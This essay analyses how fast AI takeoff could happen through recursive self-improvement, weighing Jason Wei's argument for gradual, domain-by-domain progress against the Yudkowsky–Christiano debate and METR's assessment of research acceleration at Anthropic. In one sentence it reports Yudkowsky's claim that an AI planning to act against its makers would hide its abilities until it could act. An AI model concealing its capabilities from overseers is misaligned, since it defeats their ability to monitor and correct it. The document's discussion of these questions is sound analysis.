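# Gradual or fast takeoff: whether AI self-improvement would come domain by domain

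## Takeoff, self-improvement and how language models are trained

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff takes between days and about a year. A gradual takeoff spreads over many years, with useful intermediate systems along the way. Which is more likely depends largely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build even better AI, with or without people in the process. If each generation speeds up work on the next by enough, years of progress could shrink to months. In mid-2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei argued that self-improvement will not cause a fast takeoff, partly because it will come by degrees and at different rates for different tasks. Other writers agree that it will come by degrees but still expect it to shrink years of progress to months.

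### Good's machine and its descendants

The British mathematician Irving John Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), a paper that later writers usually date to 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. Good's opening sentence claims that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so he did not mean the argument as a warning.

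Good's argument starts from a machine that already beats people at everything, so it doesn't cover machines that beat people at some things and fail at others. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, points out that Good left the repetition implicit, in which the first machine builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better at building machines than the one before. Good's premises also don't establish how much better each machine would be or how long each round would take.

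Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, made the repetition the centre of the argument. In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, an essay of 1 December 2008, he held that a process capable of real progress in developing other processes should do one of two things when someone turns it on itself: flatline, or "FOOM", his word for a runaway rise. His reasoning was that gains feed back into the search for further gains. If each improvement makes too little difference to the finding of the next, the process dies out. If it makes more than enough, the process runs away, and only a very exact law of diminishing returns would hold it at anything like a human pace. (Whether the balance really has to be so exact is a question about the mathematics of feedback.)

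In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long it would take to get from the first human-level machine to a radically superintelligent one. A slow takeoff would take decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. He treated the speed of takeoff as the effort that goes into making the system smarter divided by the system's resistance to that effort. Beyond a point he called the crossover, most of the effort comes from the system itself, so the effort grows as the system becomes more capable. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely but did not rule out a slow one.

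Later writers used the same adjectives for different lengths of time. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, defines a fast takeoff as one that lasts days or even hours and a slow takeoff as one that lasts months or years. A six-month takeoff is therefore slow by CeSIA's definition, moderate by Bostrom's, and fast by the one at the start of this section. An expert's forecast of a "slow takeoff" is thus of little use to readers unless it includes a number.

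### Yudkowsky and Christiano

In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson on a blog. Hanson expected AI to change the world as farming and industry had, through many inventions by many people over decades or centuries. Yudkowsky expected one project to get far ahead of everyone else in a few hours or a few years, depending on when one starts counting. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, later argued the gradualist side. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, retells his long exchange with Yudkowsky.

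*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) defines a slow takeoff by world output alone. A takeoff is slow if output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would be much faster than present growth. World output now doubles about every 25 years, which is growth of just under 3% a year. Doubling in four years means about 19% a year for the whole world, about twice China's rate in its boom decades. Christiano also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. If, purely for illustration, doublings of eight, four, two and one years followed one another, the world economy would grow sixteenfold in fifteen years, and the takeoff would still count as slow.

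The word "slow" can also mislead. The forum post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* complains that people use "slow" when they mean "smooth". A smooth takeoff may well reach any given level of AI earlier than a sudden one, since useful AI is in use sooner.

Christiano argues that somebody could have built a slightly worse version of any machine a little earlier. A slightly worse version of a world-changing machine would itself change the world, so the economy should be in upheaval well before the most powerful systems arrive. He thinks the history of technology mostly supports this view, since ships, computers and chess programs all improved along fairly even curves. He is less certain than his role in the debate suggests, and puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

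Yudkowsky agrees that worse versions will exist, but argues that they need not matter much. A nuclear pile in which each neutron produces 0.999 others is nearly identical to one in which each produces 1.001, but the reaction dies away in the first and grows without help in the second. He adds two reasons why economic growth figures might look ordinary up to the last moment. Regulators can keep half-capable systems off the market for years (he has said, apparently in earnest, that AI may destroy the world before an ordinary person can buy a self-driving car). A system planning to act against its makers would also have good reason to hide its ability until it could do so.

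Yudkowsky's favourite precedent is the human species. Neurons increased about fourfold from chimpanzee to human, much as they had from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee, but only the later step led to mathematics and spacecraft. Christiano replies that natural selection never bred chimpanzees for science or toolmaking, so large, easy gains in those abilities were still available. AI companies do select for usefulness at every step, and would make such gains as soon as they became possible. Yudkowsky answers that nobody bred humans for nuclear physics either. Selection for chipping flint and outwitting rivals produced brains that could also do physics, which suggests that generality can arrive all at once.

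The Astral Codex Ten essay recommends placing little weight on the chimpanzee comparison, and this seems right. It rests on the history of one species, and both sides can cite other examples. Those who expect a sudden takeoff can point to the atomic bomb and the Wright brothers, while those who expect a gradual one can point to the Industrial Revolution and chess programs.

Christiano and Yudkowsky come closest to engaging with each other's arguments when they discuss self-improvement. Christiano argues that AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky doesn't deny this, but answers that "before" could mean a month before, or an hour, and that Christiano has assumed without saying so that it means several years. Yudkowsky is right about the logic, because the premise doesn't specify how much time separates the two. Any argument that AI will improve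 slowly because it will improve by degrees has the same gap.

This does not mean that the interval is short. According to the essay, AI coding assistants already speed up AI research a little, so in a weak sense the loop is running. A sudden jump from here would require a long stretch in which better AI adds almost nothing to research, followed by an abrupt increase in its contribution. It is fair to expect people who predict this pattern to provide positive evidence for it. However, smooth growth so far supports Christiano's view less than it seems to, because Yudkowsky also predicts smooth growth until the jump. Neither of the two doublings in Christiano's test has happened, so the test has no result yet.

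### Four questions that "fast" runs together

The quarrel is hard to follow partly because "fast" and "slow" serve as answers to four separate questions:

1. How long does the takeoff last?
2. Does progress contain jumps?
3. Do all abilities rise at once?
4. How much of the work does AI do without people?

The length of a takeoff depends on how its start and end are defined. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Tom Davidson, who builds economic models of AI progress, measures from when AI could readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to when it could do 100%. Assuming that general human-level AI arrives by 2100, he gives about a 25% chance that this takes under a year, 50% that it takes under three years and 80% that it takes under ten. When he applies the same thresholds to AI research alone, the chances drop to about 10%, 30% and 70%. Both sets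 of figures come from the same view of the future. The economy-wide period is likely to be shorter because he expects AI to take over AI research before the rest of the economy, so AI is already doing much to speed up its own development when that period starts.

CeSIA describes jumps as a matter of surprise, and they have no fixed relation to speed. Davidson's own forecast is the standard example of progress that is both continuous and fast. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, another Astral Codex Ten essay, compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though every point is only a little higher than the point a millimetre away. In that forecast, AI goes from being able to do a fifth of human jobs, by economic value, to being able to do all of them in about three years, and clearly superhuman systems follow within one more year. Similarly, a quantity that doubles every month never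 jumps, but it grows about four-thousandfold in a year. A takeoff could just as well be slow and have jumps, if it consisted of a few startling breakthroughs decades apart.

AI progress can be uneven across domains and still be fast within one of them. A domain is a family of tasks, such as playing Go, that share a kind of data and a way of checking answers. In 2017, DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without any human games by playing itself millions of times. Within days, according to Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*, it could defeat earlier versions of the program that had already beaten the world's best players. This self-improvement was extremely fast but confined to Go, and AlphaGo Zero got no better at chess or English while it trained.

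Definitions also differ on how much of the work AI does. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies "recursive self-improvement" to everything from people doing nearly all the work to AI doing all of it, including loops that soon fizzle out. Huang's *Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a much narrower definition from the AI company Anthropic, an AI system that can autonomously design and develop its own successor. Self-improvement began years ago under the broad definition but has not yet begun under the narrow one. Der Spiegel (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that self-improvement in the narrow sense "could arrive before most institutions are prepared". Scientific American reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described a middle position in October 2025: "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy".

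### How developers make a language model

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. It takes in text and assigns a probability to every word or part of a word that could come next. Training is the process of setting the weights.

Pretraining comes first and usually takes the most text. Developers run an enormous body of writing and computer code through the model. At each position, a training program compares the model's prediction with the fragment of text that comes next, then shifts all the weights slightly to make that fragment more probable. After trillions of comparisons, the model has picked up grammar, facts, programming languages and a fair amount of reasoning, because all of these help with prediction. At this stage the model uses them only to continue text, so if it is given an exam question, it may well produce a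 second exam question instead of answering the first.

Post-training is all the training after that, and it shapes the model's behaviour and skills. Developers collect examples of good answers and train the model to imitate them, making small changes to its weights as before. They also collect preferences by asking people to choose the better of two answers to the same request. A common method uses these choices to train a second model to predict which answers people will like, then adjusts the language model until its answers score well with the second model.

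That last adjustment is already a kind of reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, some procedure scores each attempt, and the training program makes the steps in high-scoring attempts more probable and those in low-scoring attempts less probable. For a mathematics problem, the score can come from comparing the final number with the known answer, and for a programming task, from running the code. This method doesn't require anyone to write out a solution, but it does require a score that tracks quality, which is far easier to supply for some tasks than for others.

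"A model training a model" can therefore mean several jobs, some much more important than others. In pretraining, an existing model can filter the text its successor learns from, rewrite poor passages or write new ones. It can also serve as a teacher whose predictions a smaller model copies, although copying mostly spreads abilities that already exist. In the part of post-training that relies on examples and preferences, the older model can write the sample answers and choose between pairs of answers, as people used to do. In reinforcement learning, it can invent tasks, write the tests that check the attempts, or judge the attempts itself.

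Other jobs apply to all the stages. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists cases in which AI found better procedures for adjusting a neural network's weights (2016) and a more efficient method of matrix multiplication (2022), which takes up most of a model's computing time. It also lists more recent cases in which AI wrote code for new AI systems and ran experiments to improve them. According to a Scientific American article written soon after November 2025, people still made the higher-level decisions about what to try next and whether the result counted as an improvement.

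In nearly all these cases, the "self" in "self-improvement" is slightly inaccurate. A language model's weights ordinarily stay fixed during everyday use, so its work improves a successor rather than the model itself. The successor has to go through some or all of this training before it can contribute to the next round.

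## Wei's argument that self-improvement will be gradual

In mid-2025, Jason Wei, then a researcher at OpenAI, posted an argument on X about this step, in which one model trains the next. He had helped develop several of the methods involved. *Key Ideas in AI in 2025* (Kim, 2025) reprints the Stanford AI Club's introduction to a talk Wei gave later that year. The introduction credits him with helping to invent chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and with co-creating OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and its research tool Deep Research.

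### The post

Wei grants that AI does not yet improve itself and that it will be a "game-changer" when it does, but he calls it obvious that no fast takeoff will follow. He expects the process to be "extremely gradual across many years, probably a decade". The post is a few hundred words long and Wei calls it a rant at the end, so it would be unfair to judge it as a paper. It gives three reasons, which support different conclusions.

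His first reason is that self-improvement (models training themselves) is not binary. He imagines GPT-5 training GPT-6, at a time when OpenAI had released neither. GPT-5 would not go overnight from being unable to do this to doing it superbly. Its first attempts would probably waste a lot of time and computing power compared with human researchers, and it would overtake them only after many trials.

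Wei argues that a model able to train itself would not improve at everything at once, because some skills are harder to improve than others. Self-improvement might at first work only on faults that developers already know how to fix in post-training, such as poor style and basic hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). Mathematics and coding would follow, since they take more work but have established methods. He places speaking Tlingit, a Native American language with about 500 speakers by his count, at the hardest end. The only way developers know to make a model better at such a language is to collect more data, which takes time.

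Wei's third reason, which he says may be controversial, is that progress depends on experiments. He notes that "ruthlessly empirical" researchers came to dominate AI. If reading every biology paper were enough to reveal the cure for cancer, or if reading every machine-learning paper and mastering all of mathematics were enough to train GPT-10 perfectly, the best AI researchers would instead be the people who had read the most papers and studied the most theory. A very intelligent agent might design experiments two or even five times better than those of the best people, but it would still have to wait for them to run.

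Wei calls the conclusion obvious but one of the reasons for it controversial. This is odd, especially since the forecast of a decade depends most on that reason.

### The talk, and what Wei has said since

By the time of the Stanford talk, Wei had moved to Meta Superintelligence Labs. Two written summaries of the talk agree that he again rejected a fast takeoff, but he seems to have meant something different by the term. According to *AI in 2025*, he thought it almost certainly wrong that AI would suddenly become superhuman in every domain at once. He instead described a jagged edge, with peaks such as higher mathematics and valleys where models still make mistakes. For example, ChatGPT said for a long time that 9.11 is greater than 9.9.

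Wei also offered rules of thumb for guessing which abilities will improve fastest. Digital tasks should improve faster than physical ones, tasks that people find easy should generally come before those they find hard, and plentiful data should help. *Jason Wei — 3 Key Ideas in AI in 2025* gives an exception to the last rule. Where a single clear score exists, a system can produce its own practice data, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did by playing games against itself. Wei expected slower progress in low-resource languages (those with too little recorded text or speech for the usual training methods), robotics, plumbing and hairdressing.

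According to *AI in 2025*, Wei also predicted that AI research could be automated by 2027. This is a second-hand report of one remark in a talk, and the other summary does not mention it, so it deserves some caution. If the report is accurate, it is compatible with Wei's forecast of a decade of gradual change only if research stays slow after AI has taken it over. Wei's argument would then depend on experiments causing nearly all of the delay.

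Wei expects faster progress in his other writing from 2025 than he does in the post. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, he argues that the easier a task's answers are to check, the easier it is to train AI on that task. He predicts that within the next few years AI will solve any solvable problem that meets his five conditions for easy checking. As of April 2026, *Thoughts*, the list of short posts on his website, had no entries newer than 2025 and no title about takeoff. He seems to have neither repeated nor withdrawn his forecast of a decade.

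### Three premises and two conclusions

Without its examples, the argument has three premises:

1. The ability to train a successor comes in degrees.
2. Domains differ in how hard they are to improve.
3. Experiments limit the pace of research, however clever the researcher.

Wei draws two conclusions from these: that improvement will not arrive everywhere at once, and that it will be slow. In the post's closing summary, he moves from "each domain has its own rate of progress" to "an acceleration and not a fast takeoff" within three sentences, and a reader could easily take the two for a single claim. They are very different claims for anyone who wants to know how much time there will be to prepare.

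Premises 1 and 2 are good reasons to think that improvement will not arrive everywhere at once. If AI gets better at training models gradually, there will be a period when it trains them badly, and if some domains resist improvement more than others, the easy ones will come first. Neither premise includes a length of time, so Yudkowsky's reply to Christiano about the word "before" also applies to premise 1.

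Wei says that GPT-5 would need many trials to overtake human researchers. How long that would take depends on the length of each trial and how many can run at once. Twenty trials run one after another would take five years if each lasted three months, but under three weeks if each lasted a day. The slowness in the GPT-5 example therefore comes from premise 3, the one about experiments.

The stage at which a model is only partly competent may also matter more than the post allows. In Wei's *AI research is a max-performance domain*, another of his short essays, he observes that a researcher can be world-class by being very good at one part of the job. Someone in the field can have tens of failed projects a year and still succeed by producing a seminal work every few years. If this holds for machines, a model that botches most of its attempts could still move AI research forward, as long as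 somebody can afford the failures. (Human researchers with glaring weaknesses do have colleagues to cover for them, so the comparison is not exact. A half-competent model would presumably have human colleagues too.)

### Five domains at three speeds

A small example shows the gap between the two conclusions. Suppose a single number measures the capability of the best AI, starting at 1, and AI masters five domains when that number reaches 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 respectively. The example assumes premise 2, since the hardest domain is sixteen times as demanding as the easiest. It also assumes premise 1, because capability rises smoothly, without skipping any values.

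The table gives the year in which AI masters each domain under three assumptions about how capability grows. In the first, capability rises by 1 each year, so after t years it equals 1 + t. In the second, it doubles every year. In the third, it follows the hyperbolic curve 1/(1 − t), which climbs ever more steeply as t approaches one year.

| Growth of capability | Needs 1 | Needs 2 | Needs 4 | Needs 8 | Needs 16 |
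|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 1 + t | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Doubling every year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Hyperbolic, 1/(1 − t) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.94 |

AI reaches the domains in the same order in all three cases, and never all at once. The whole sequence takes fifteen years with linear growth, four with yearly doubling and just over eleven months with hyperbolic growth, so the order alone isn't enough to tell which kind of growth is happening. The last domain comes eight years after the one before it with linear growth, which leaves plenty of time to anticipate it, but only about three weeks after with hyperbolic growth.

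The three cases differ in feedback, the extent to which present capability speeds up further progress. With linear growth there is none, so a system at 16 improves no faster than a system at 1. With yearly doubling, the pace of improvement is proportional to capability. In the hyperbolic case it is proportional to the square of capability, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. That curve reaches infinite capability after exactly one year, which no real process could do, but a real process would only have to follow it as far as 16.

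*CS 2881r Week 6 Recursive Self-Improvement*, a write-up from a Harvard course on AI safety, gets similar behaviour from two equations. Intelligence I grows at a rate proportional to I^α × C^(1−α), where C is the available computing power and α sets the relative weight of I and C. Computing power grows at a rate proportional to I^c. If c is below 1, growth is polynomial (linear growth is the simplest case) and there is no explosion. If c equals 1, growth is exponential. If c is above 1, intelligence reaches infinity in a finite time. The exponent c measures how strongly smarter systems add to the supply of computing power, and Wei's first two premises have no bearing on its value.

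The early part of the three curves is a poor guide to the rest. The linear and hyperbolic curves start at the same speed, and after a tenth of a year capability is 1.10 on the linear curve and 1.11 on the hyperbolic one. In mid-2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that his company had begun to glimpse its systems improving themselves. He called the improvement "slow for now, but undeniable", as quoted in The Decoder's *Meta sees early signs of self-improving AI*. Even if he was right, that would fit any row of the table.

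A steeper gradient of difficulty supports Wei's argument only if feedback is weak. If a sixth domain required a capability of 1,024, AI would master it after 1,023 years with linear growth and after ten with yearly doubling, which happens to match the decade in Wei's post. With hyperbolic growth, AI would master it about three weeks after the fifth domain. The same extremely hard domain could therefore delay the end of the process by a millennium or by less than a month, depending on the strength of the feedback.

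Wei could fairly object that Tlingit does not belong on this scale. He picked it because models lack data, and somebody has to collect that data, which may take years however capable the AI becomes. This is a good point, and it means some domains could stay slow under all three kinds of growth. But the delay then comes from waiting for things to happen in the world, as in premise 3, and it affects only the domains that have to wait. It would not slow mathematics or programming unless progress there depended on Tlingit. One could insist that the takeoff lasts until AI is far better than people at everything, so that the slowest domain sets its length. But then the takeoff would count as gradual even if AI surpassed people at every kind of work except hairdressing within six months.

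### How much delay experiments provide

The forecast of a slow process therefore depends on premise 3 and on how strong the feedback is. These are related, since waiting for experiments is one thing that could keep the feedback weak. As a rough figure, Wei allows that a very smart agent might design experiments two to five times better than ours. If that made research two to five times as fast, a decade's progress at the present rate would take two to five years. Wei can reasonably call this an acceleration and not a fast takeoff, but few people would experience it as "extremely gradual".

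Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had used much larger numbers only weeks earlier. In a blog post quoted by Fortune (2025), he raised the possibility of doing "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month", a speed-up of 10 or 120 times. He wrote this as an "if", and he distinguished AI that helps human researchers from a system that rewrites its own code, though he called the former a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". Like Wei, he thought the process had started small and could grow by stages, but they differ over the size of the speed-up.

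Wei's argument also requires his factor of five to be a ceiling. If the first AI researcher designs experiments five times better than ours and its successor designs them ten times better, the gains compound and the table's lower rows become relevant again. He doesn't explain why the ceiling would be five rather than fifty. The success of empirical researchers shows that people need experiments, but not how much a better mind could learn from each one or how long the experiments have to be. In an essay on the daily rhythm of his work, Wei says that small experiments give researchers several results quickly, while big bets can mean a long period of uncertainty. The pace of self-improvement depends heavily on how far AI research could get with small experiments.

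People on the other side of the debate take this premise seriously. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines whether better software alone could make progress accelerate with a roughly fixed stock of chips. Two of the difficulties it considers are close to Wei's: finding better algorithms may require fast-growing computing power, and new systems take time to train. Its central question, whether the returns to software research are greater or less than one, is also about feedback. Nathan Lambert thinks friction will keep the feedback weak. In *Lossy self-improvement*, from his newsletter Interconnects, he expects progress to look more linear than exponential in retrospect.

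Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer and the head of the lab that Wei joined, accepts something like premise 3 but still expects an explosion. In November 2026 he responded to an Anthropic researcher's claim to have used the company's Claude model to help prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. According to Anews' *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026), he thinks that if AI can help with a problem that hard, the main remaining constraints are specialised knowledge, technical infrastructure and experimentation. Wei similarly closes by remarking that progress has many bottlenecks besides raw intelligence. But Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* quotes Wang as saying that models will be intelligent enough to "automate all of AI research" and to be "clearly superhuman at improving themselves".

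Based on his second premise, Wei expects mathematics to be one of the domains where AI improves early, because developers have established methods for it. A proof, even of the Riemann hypothesis, is therefore weak evidence about work that depends on long experiments. Wang also runs a lab that is spending heavily to build such systems, and his post reads more as a prediction than an argument. It does show that two people can agree that experiments are a constraint but disagree completely about how much they limit progress.

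Wei's opening statement that AI does not yet improve itself still holds under Anthropic's narrow definition of self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in 2026, says that "we are not there yet" and that getting there is not inevitable. It also reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. That exceeds Wei's multiplier of five, but it measures only code, and a lab can write eight times as much code without running eight times as many experiments or learning eight times as much from them.

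### Scarce data and costly compute

In a 2026 essay, the computer scientist Mark Riedl also argued that takeoff would be slow, but his reasons were that data is scarce and computing power is expensive. His argument does not depend on Wei's gradient of difficulty, since a shortage of data or computing power could hold back easy domains as well as hard ones.

Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* covers the data half of the argument. It accepts that AI development could become fully automated if the present trend continues. Many people think this would be enough to cause an intelligence explosion in under a year, a premise Transformer finds in the *AI 2027* scenario and the essay *Situational Awareness*. A shortage of data is a reason to doubt that premise, because an automated researcher might write a flawless training program and still have too little to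 train on. The system can make its own practice material where a computer can score the answers, but in other domains the examples have to come from people or the physical world, which limits how fast they arrive. Wei's problem with Tlingit would then be common to a great many domains.

Computing power is a different kind of constraint. If each generation of models needs a much larger training run than the last, a lab has to pay for more chips and electricity or wait longer for the result, and a more capable model does not by itself produce either chips or electricity. In the five-domain example, shortages of data and computing power make each further doubling harder, which could make a hyperbolic curve more linear. But getting the same result with less data and computing power is one of the main things AI researchers work on, and automated researchers would presumably work on it too.

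## Can a model be partly able to train its successor?

Wei's first premise is that the ability to train a successor comes in degrees. In mid-2025 he could illustrate it only with an imagined GPT-5 that trained GPT-6 badly. Since then, AI companies have published figures on how much of their own research AI does, and an outside group has spent eleven weeks inside one company studying its progress. This evidence supports the premise. It also suggests that a model that can do only part of the job can already change the pace of research considerably, which one wouldn't expect from Wei's example.

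### From copied snippets to a closed loop

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic sets out a rough scale of AI's part in its work, based on the company's history. From 2021 to 2023, its staff wrote code and documents on laptops, as people at any technology company did. From 2023 to 2025, they asked chatbots for short pieces of code and copied the answers into a text editor. Then came coding agents, which are programs that let a language model act on a computer. These agents wrote and edited code on their own, sometimes entire files. At the stage labeled "today", agents also run code and hand hours of work to other agents. At the final stage, "closing the loop", dated "20XX?", agents would build and train models themselves.

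The steps on this scale differ mainly in how much work an agent does before a person looks at it, from a few lines to a file to several hours' work. Self-improvement has no obvious starting point on the scale, which is what Wei's premise would predict.

These stages show when each way of working arrived, but not how much of the research it covers. Anthropic tries to measure that with its R&D Automation Index. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" refers to a level of the index called AL4, at which people still supervise the work. Anthropic also notes that its own models made the ratings. If they overstate Claude's role, the 26% is too high. A constant bias would not explain the rise over those six months, though a change in how the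 models rate the work could explain part of it.

OpenAI made a similar claim in the same month. In *Research acceleration*, it announced that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks, of a kind that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported, in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, that people had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. Since that figure leaves out the tasks that failed, agents succeeded without help in fewer than half of all their attempts at this length. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, towards which it is "making strong progress", as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using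 AI to speed up its own development?*

Each company graded itself on its own scale, so the two claims cannot be compared. Both companies still describe a system that does a substantial share of the research but cannot yet be left to do all of it, though whether that research is any good is a separate question. Systems like Wei's hypothetical half-competent GPT-5 now exist, but they work alongside people who catch their mistakes.

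### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly to analyse the data.

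METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster, and how much of any acceleration came from AI. A large acceleration would have been surprising, because research tends to yield less as the easy discoveries run out, and progress had depended heavily on increases in computing power. So METR thought some other input would have to grow very fast to double the pace of progress.

Most of the METR staff on the project now think this has happened. They estimate that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They are very uncertain about the figure and would not be surprised if the truth were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

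The main public evidence is a capabilities index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. Anthropic keeps its own version, called AECI, of the index that the research group Epoch AI publishes. METR plotted the scores of Anthropic's models against time and found that the slope since October 2025 is 1.9 times as steep as the slope before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

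The confidence interval reflects only part of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices of analysis give estimates from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from every developer. It says the gap could arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does.

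The estimate also depends on models that nobody outside the company can test. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that the documentation for Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's released models, gave an acceleration of 1.7 times, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express mentions three of these, whose training ended between July and October 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single step up at Anthropic's Mythos model and an otherwise unchanged rate, but he argues that the internal models rule this out. He may be right, but his argument then depends heavily on a few recent data points, where a trend is hardest to judge.

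The restriction to "well-specified" tasks also matters. Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR means tasks that a computer program or a language model can grade, as opposed to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. Well-specified tasks are also the easiest to train on, so the index may be measuring the abilities most likely to improve quickly. A company could double its pace on such tasks while its models improved no faster than before at running long, ill-defined projects.

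According to METR, the estimate could be too high if Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow, since any normal year would look fast by comparison. It could also be too low, because some growth rates have risen further in recent months and growth on AECI has at times understated growth in real-world effects. The evidence for some acceleration is considerably better than the evidence for a twofold acceleration.

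### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes most of the acceleration to AI, perhaps about 80%, but calls that judgement substantially uncertain. It thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since.

The 80% is AI's share of the increase in pace, not its share of the research. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, Anthropic would still be moving at 1.2 times the old rate without AI. AI would then be multiplying the pace by 2 divided by 1.2, or about 1.7.

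Months earlier, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, by the writer Benjamin Todd, considered whether AI was making Anthropic's researchers three times as fast and concluded that other explanations were more plausible. One was that Anthropic had made its newest model, Mythos, much larger. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, so Todd inferred that it was about five times the size, and a company can't repeat a jump like that every few months. METR's finding on compute counts against this as an explanation for the whole year, though it could still explain part of the rise in the spring. Todd had only public information, and much of the evidence that persuaded METR came from models that did not exist when he wrote.

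Anthropic's staff told METR that the gains come mainly from AI that assists researchers, and much less from autonomous AI work. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. The finding about assistance is the most useful one for judging Wei's premise, because a model can speed up a training project without being able to run one. It can write the code for an experiment that a person designed, look for the fault when a run fails, or analyse the results overnight. In Wei's example, the model is no use until it overtakes human researchers, but a model is useful much earlier when people can choose which jobs to give it.

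Staff claim far larger gains than METR does. In informal company Slack polls, people who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. Infobae notes that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by as much.

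METR (2026) had made similar complaints in its May review of Anthropic's February risk report. It criticised a staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also faulted Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. The November assessment suggests that this last criticism was fair.

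The eightfold increase in code at Anthropic is a more objective measure. Thomas Kwa (2026), who works at METR, estimated what it implies for a researcher's total output. He assumes that code is still as good and as concise as it was before 2025, and finds that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's effective output in every standard economic model he tried. But he notes that colleagues at METR disagree, and that Claude rather than a second person checked the mathematics. The assumption is also doubtful, because agents that write three lines where a person would have written one could inflate the count without adding any research.

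The forum post *My picture of the present in AI*, written early in 2026 before Anthropic announced Mythos, gives a lower outside estimate of the speed-up in research engineering, about 1.4 times at the start of the year and 1.6 times at OpenAI and Anthropic a little later. Coding agents help more with engineering than with other parts of research, so the speed-up of research as a whole would have been smaller. The staff polls, Kwa's calculation and this estimate measure different things, so averaging them would be a mistake. METR's factor of about 1.7 is the only one of the four that concerns how fast the models improve.

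METR saw no evidence that algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data would be a significant bottleneck over the next twelve months, and concluded that there is a significant risk of further acceleration. However, its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, and METR says it is not confident in the assessment. This finding is the one most worth checking, because Wei's forecast rests mainly on experiments being a bottleneck, but Anthropic has withheld the analysis behind METR's finding.

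### The evidence Anthropic withheld

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under the terms of access, Anthropic could remove any information that was not already public, and METR could disclose the removals and say whether its conclusions depended on the missing parts. Its conclusions do depend on them, and METR writes that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but readers must trust its judgement more than is ideal. Even with full access, METR and Anthropic researchers were unsure how to fit the evidence together, because much of it had several plausible interpretations.

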